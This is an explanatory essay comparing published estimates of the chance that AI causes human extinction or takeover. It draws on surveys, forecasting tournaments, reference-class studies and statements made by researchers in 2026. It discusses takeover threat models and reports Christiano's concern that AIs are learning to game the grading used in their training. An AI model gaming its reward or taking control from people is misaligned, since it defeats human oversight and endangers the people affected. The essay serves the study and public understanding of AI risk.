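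Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from survival instead in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They consider a simple argument that AIs will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either claim is false, which could happen in four ways:

1. Scientific barriers keep AIs from becoming extremely powerful.
2. People ban the research that would make them so.
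3. Extremely powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
4. People can reliably detect and disable the AIs that would destroy it.

Doom requires all four stories to fail. If a, b, c and d are the chances that each story comes true, given that those before it have failed, then

P(doom) = (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c) × (1 − d).

Someone who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance gets a p(doom) of about 6%, while someone who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%. To get below 1%, a person would need to be quite confident in at least one story or fairly hopeful about all of them. If three of the stories each had a 50% chance, for instance, the fourth would need a chance of more than 92%.

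This method requires optimists to say what they are relying on. A reader who is counting on a ban, for example, should be working to get one. The method's weakness is that one number, c, covers very different outcomes. The third story includes an AI that does what people want, but it could also include an AI that takes over and keeps people alive because it cares about them slightly. That second outcome counts as survival if "destroying humanity" means killing people, but not if disempowering them is enough. Two people could therefore agree on every prediction and still choose different values for c.

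### Estimates that keep the outcomes apart

Christiano separated the outcomes more clearly than most writers in his April 2023 post *My views on "doom"*. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, including by later AIs that AIs build | 22% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

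The 22% for takeover combines 15% for AIs that people build and 7% for a takeover further down the line. The 20% for mass death combines 11% from takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other mass deaths and 15% for ruining the future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, because he might say 33%, 50% or 66% on different days for the same belief.

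On these figures, at least half of takeovers would kill most people, which is close to Greenblatt's view. Christiano gave no separate figure for extinction. He also argued that an AI that cared even slightly about people would probably not kill everybody, so it is a misreading to report his 46% as a chance of extinction.

A reference class is a group of past events whose frequency might help predict a similar new one. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects several for superhuman AI. Depending on which classes are used and how they are combined, the estimated chance that such AI causes extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages of roughly 0.03% to 4%. The estimated share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranges from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%.

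One of his reference classes is the arrival of humans among other animals. In some places, up to two-thirds of large animal species died out soon after people arrived, but far fewer mammals have gone extinct overall, and his weighted average for this class is about 7%. Known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, average about 0.005%. On his figures, an AI that resembles a new species is therefore more than a thousand times as dangerous as one that resembles these known threats.

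Another class is inventions that seemed threatening at the time. None has caused human extinction, but that doesn't make the risk zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that acts as if people had seen half an extinction and half a safe invention before they started counting. After n threatening inventions and no extinction, the estimate for the next one is

0.5 ÷ (n + 1).

That gives about 6% after seven inventions and 0.6% after 80, close to the ends of his range for this class. So the estimate depends on whether someone counts broad categories, such as weapons, or every alarming device separately. It also depends on the half an extinction he put in at the start, as he acknowledges.

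His finding that AI control is much more likely than extinction fits the arguments about dispersal and slight care. But his measure of control isn't the same as takeover. He bases it partly on the share of an economy that governments spend, and a government can spend 40% of GDP without having seized all power from its citizens. The measure is also an expected share, so 20% could mean that AIs will certainly control a fifth of everything, or that there is a one-in-five chance that they will control it all.

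### What surveys have asked

The most widely quoted survey is from late 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) heard from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. For the main question, researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". No question was about extinction alone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the main question, with a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

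Other respondents answered one of two variants. One added a limit of 100 years, which left the median at 5% and gave a mean of 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the 14.4% as a mean risk of extinction, although the question also covered disempowerment. The other variant asked only about disasters caused by people being unable to control AI, and its median was 10%. This is inconsistent with the general question's median of 5%, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody had to contradict themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the danger feel greater, doubling the median.

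Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the survey. Some critics said speculation about the distant future distracts people from discrimination, privacy and labour rights, and others suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace, who led the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, paid those who took part, and didn't mention risk in the invitation. About 15% responded. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

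This is a strong answer to the charge that activists produced the result, but it also means that many of the researchers behind the 5% had barely considered the question before. As a group, they seemed to find the early steps of the argument fairly plausible. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40% of them thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 came closer to asking about extinction alone, since it defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median probability of extinction caused by AI was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of people within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute gives medians of 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.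 Both groups finished forecasting a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their forecasts are best read as a record of what they thought at the time.

Both the experts and the superforecasters thought a catastrophe was several times more likely than extinction. The experts' median forecasts imply that about one AI catastrophe in four would kill nearly everyone, and the superforecasters' imply about one in six. Dividing medians gives only a rough estimate. The experts' ratio is the same as Greenblatt's 25%, but a catastrophe in the tournament didn't have to involve a takeover.

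For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts could read each other's reasons and change their answers. They rated 24 risks, and on average gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AIs with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The estimate for AI misalignment was about 17%, and fell to 9% if companies and governments took sensible, affordable precautions.

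These numbers look far more alarming than the tournament's, mostly because "catastrophic" meant something much milder. An outcome counted if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, an amount a single hurricane can cause. Axios charted the figures in its article on how AI could kill everyone, where a quick reader could mistake 21.5% for a chance of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the 18 risks into a high chance of at least one disaster, because they didn't ask about that and the disasters are probably correlated.

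| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 0.38% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 272 AI experts | Over a million deaths or $100 billion lost by 2030, for each risk | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |

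Newer surveys also don't directly measure how likely respondents think extinction is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round of questions for AI experts, superforecasters and the public about AI killing more than 10% of the world's population, which could happen without extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, which is better evidence of what they want done than of how likely they think any outcome is.

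Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from Grace's survey before the speakers began. Their mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers'. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, and AI had advanced a great deal since the survey, but people who attend such an event are also likely to be worried about existential risk already.

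### What researchers said in 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". Many reports followed, including Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

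Unlike most such estimates, Hubinger's is for extinction alone and has a date: a 10% chance within ten years. If all of that risk came through takeover, and Greenblatt were right that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, the chance of takeover in that period would have to be 40%. On Levin's darker view of what follows a takeover, a takeover chance of a little over 10% might be enough. Hubinger may also have been counting extinction without takeover, such as from a disease that people used AI to make.

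Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, put the danger at 10–20% on CNN in August. Axios quotes him adding that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In November, he and Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards AIs for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

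Christiano was talking about takeover and gave no probability. He did not predict that everyone will be dead in three years. His statement sounds more urgent than his 2023 estimate of a 15% chance of takeover by AIs that people build, mainly because of the short timeframe.

Yann LeCun agrees with Hinton that any figure is a wild guess, but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Nobody knows how likely nuclear war is either. Someone who gave it a 10% chance this century could agree with LeCun and still put the risk of doom at 1%, which is higher than most people would accept on a flight. At the other end of the range, Axios lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%.

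### Why the estimates are so far apart

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of these disagreements by studying the Lex Fridman podcast, which has interviewed many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break down what guests said between 2018 and March 2026 into conclusions and the premises behind them. They found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones.

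The models then compared optimists with pessimists, pair by pair, and looked for claims on which they contradicted each other. Koçak and colleagues call a disagreement a root if it would remain after the pair had settled all their others. Most roots were about something other than facts. Speakers mention facts most, so facts would have produced the most roots if people disagreed equally about everything they discussed.

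| Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is typical. Both think human extinction would be unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects progress to be gradual, with people developing countermeasures to each new danger. For example, if a hostile AI tried to persuade you of something, your own AI assistant would block it like a spam filter. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run for a century or more without a single bug, and there might be no second chance after a failure.

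More data about current AIs won't easily settle this disagreement, since LeCun and Yampolskiy can look at the same model and predict different things about its successors. But future events could narrow it. For example, if AI went from clearly subhuman to clearly superhuman at research in a few months, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's expectation of gradual progress.

The study covers only what people said on one podcast, and guests may have had reasons they didn't mention. Language models also did most of the sorting, though two people checked 200 of the chains of reasoning and neither objected to 196 of them. The bigger limitation for extinction is that Koçak and colleagues grouped all existential risks together, so we can't learn from the study why people who agree about takeover disagree about whether anyone would survive it. Still, Greenblatt's dispute with his readers looks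 similar to the disagreements in the study, because it is also mostly about what training would make an AI want and what the AI would do as a result.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that published estimates of doom differ partly because people define doom differently. A table that puts Amodei's 25% for a catastrophe beside Hubinger's 10% for extinction makes Amodei look more pessimistic, but he may not be, because a catastrophe need not kill everyone. Differences in definition matter less when two people argue at length, because each can find out what the other means.

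Discussion doesn't seem to bring people much closer to agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the risk worked together to find out why. The worried group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. According to Koçak and colleagues, months of structured discussion produced little agreement, and that project too found that the two sides disagreed more about how the world works than about morality.

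### What the numbers are worth

Forecasters usually earn trust by making many predictions and being right about as often as they say they will be. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, for example, it should rain about one time in ten. Nobody can build a record like that for human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it did.

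Survival tells us very little. Suppose you start out equally unsure whether the risk of extinction in the next decade is 10% or 0.1%. If everyone is still alive ten years later, the chance that the higher figure was correct becomes

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%.

If you began by putting the chance of extinction at 50%, ten safe years would barely change your estimate. Survival would be much harder to explain for a pessimist who said 99%, but most estimates are far too low for survival to refute them.

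The Persuasion Tournament scored forecasts of distant events by rewarding people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This encourages participants to take the question seriously and discourages wild answers, but it also rewards agreement even when the whole group is wrong.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific, as if he had data the public lacked, when no data supports it. This is a fair complaint about how people hear such numbers. The article also shows how easily a figure can be misreported, because it quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then describes the same figure as a chance of destruction by 2030. But readers can also misunderstand an estimate given without a number. If Hubinger had said only that extinction was a serious possibility, some readers would have understood 1% and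 others 50%.

Grace makes a similar argument for surveys. She doesn't think the researchers' forecasts are reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for closer study. But the survey does show that some people who work on AI are worried about extinction, which used to be denied. She adds that governments have to guess about the future in any case, since both regulating AI and leaving it alone are bets on how dangerous it is.

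*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the main 2023 survey question to AI models from many companies, at every available level of reasoning. The 3,220 valid answers were around 10%. They are poor evidence about the risk because the models learned from text that people wrote, including a great deal about p(doom). Thousands of their answers may therefore contain little more information than the human guesses they were trained on.

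The estimates rule out some extreme positions, at least for anyone who takes the people behind them seriously. Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence on power-seeking AI concluded, according to Rendall and colleagues, that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk was large or that there was none. Being 99.99% sure of doom or of safety would require an argument that persuades almost everyone who studies it, and neither side has one.

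How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Their argument would be almost as strong at 3%, the tournament experts' median. The superforecasters' 0.38% is still far above the risk regulators allow for a power station, but at that level Bostrom's point about the people who die while waiting for better medicine is much stronger.
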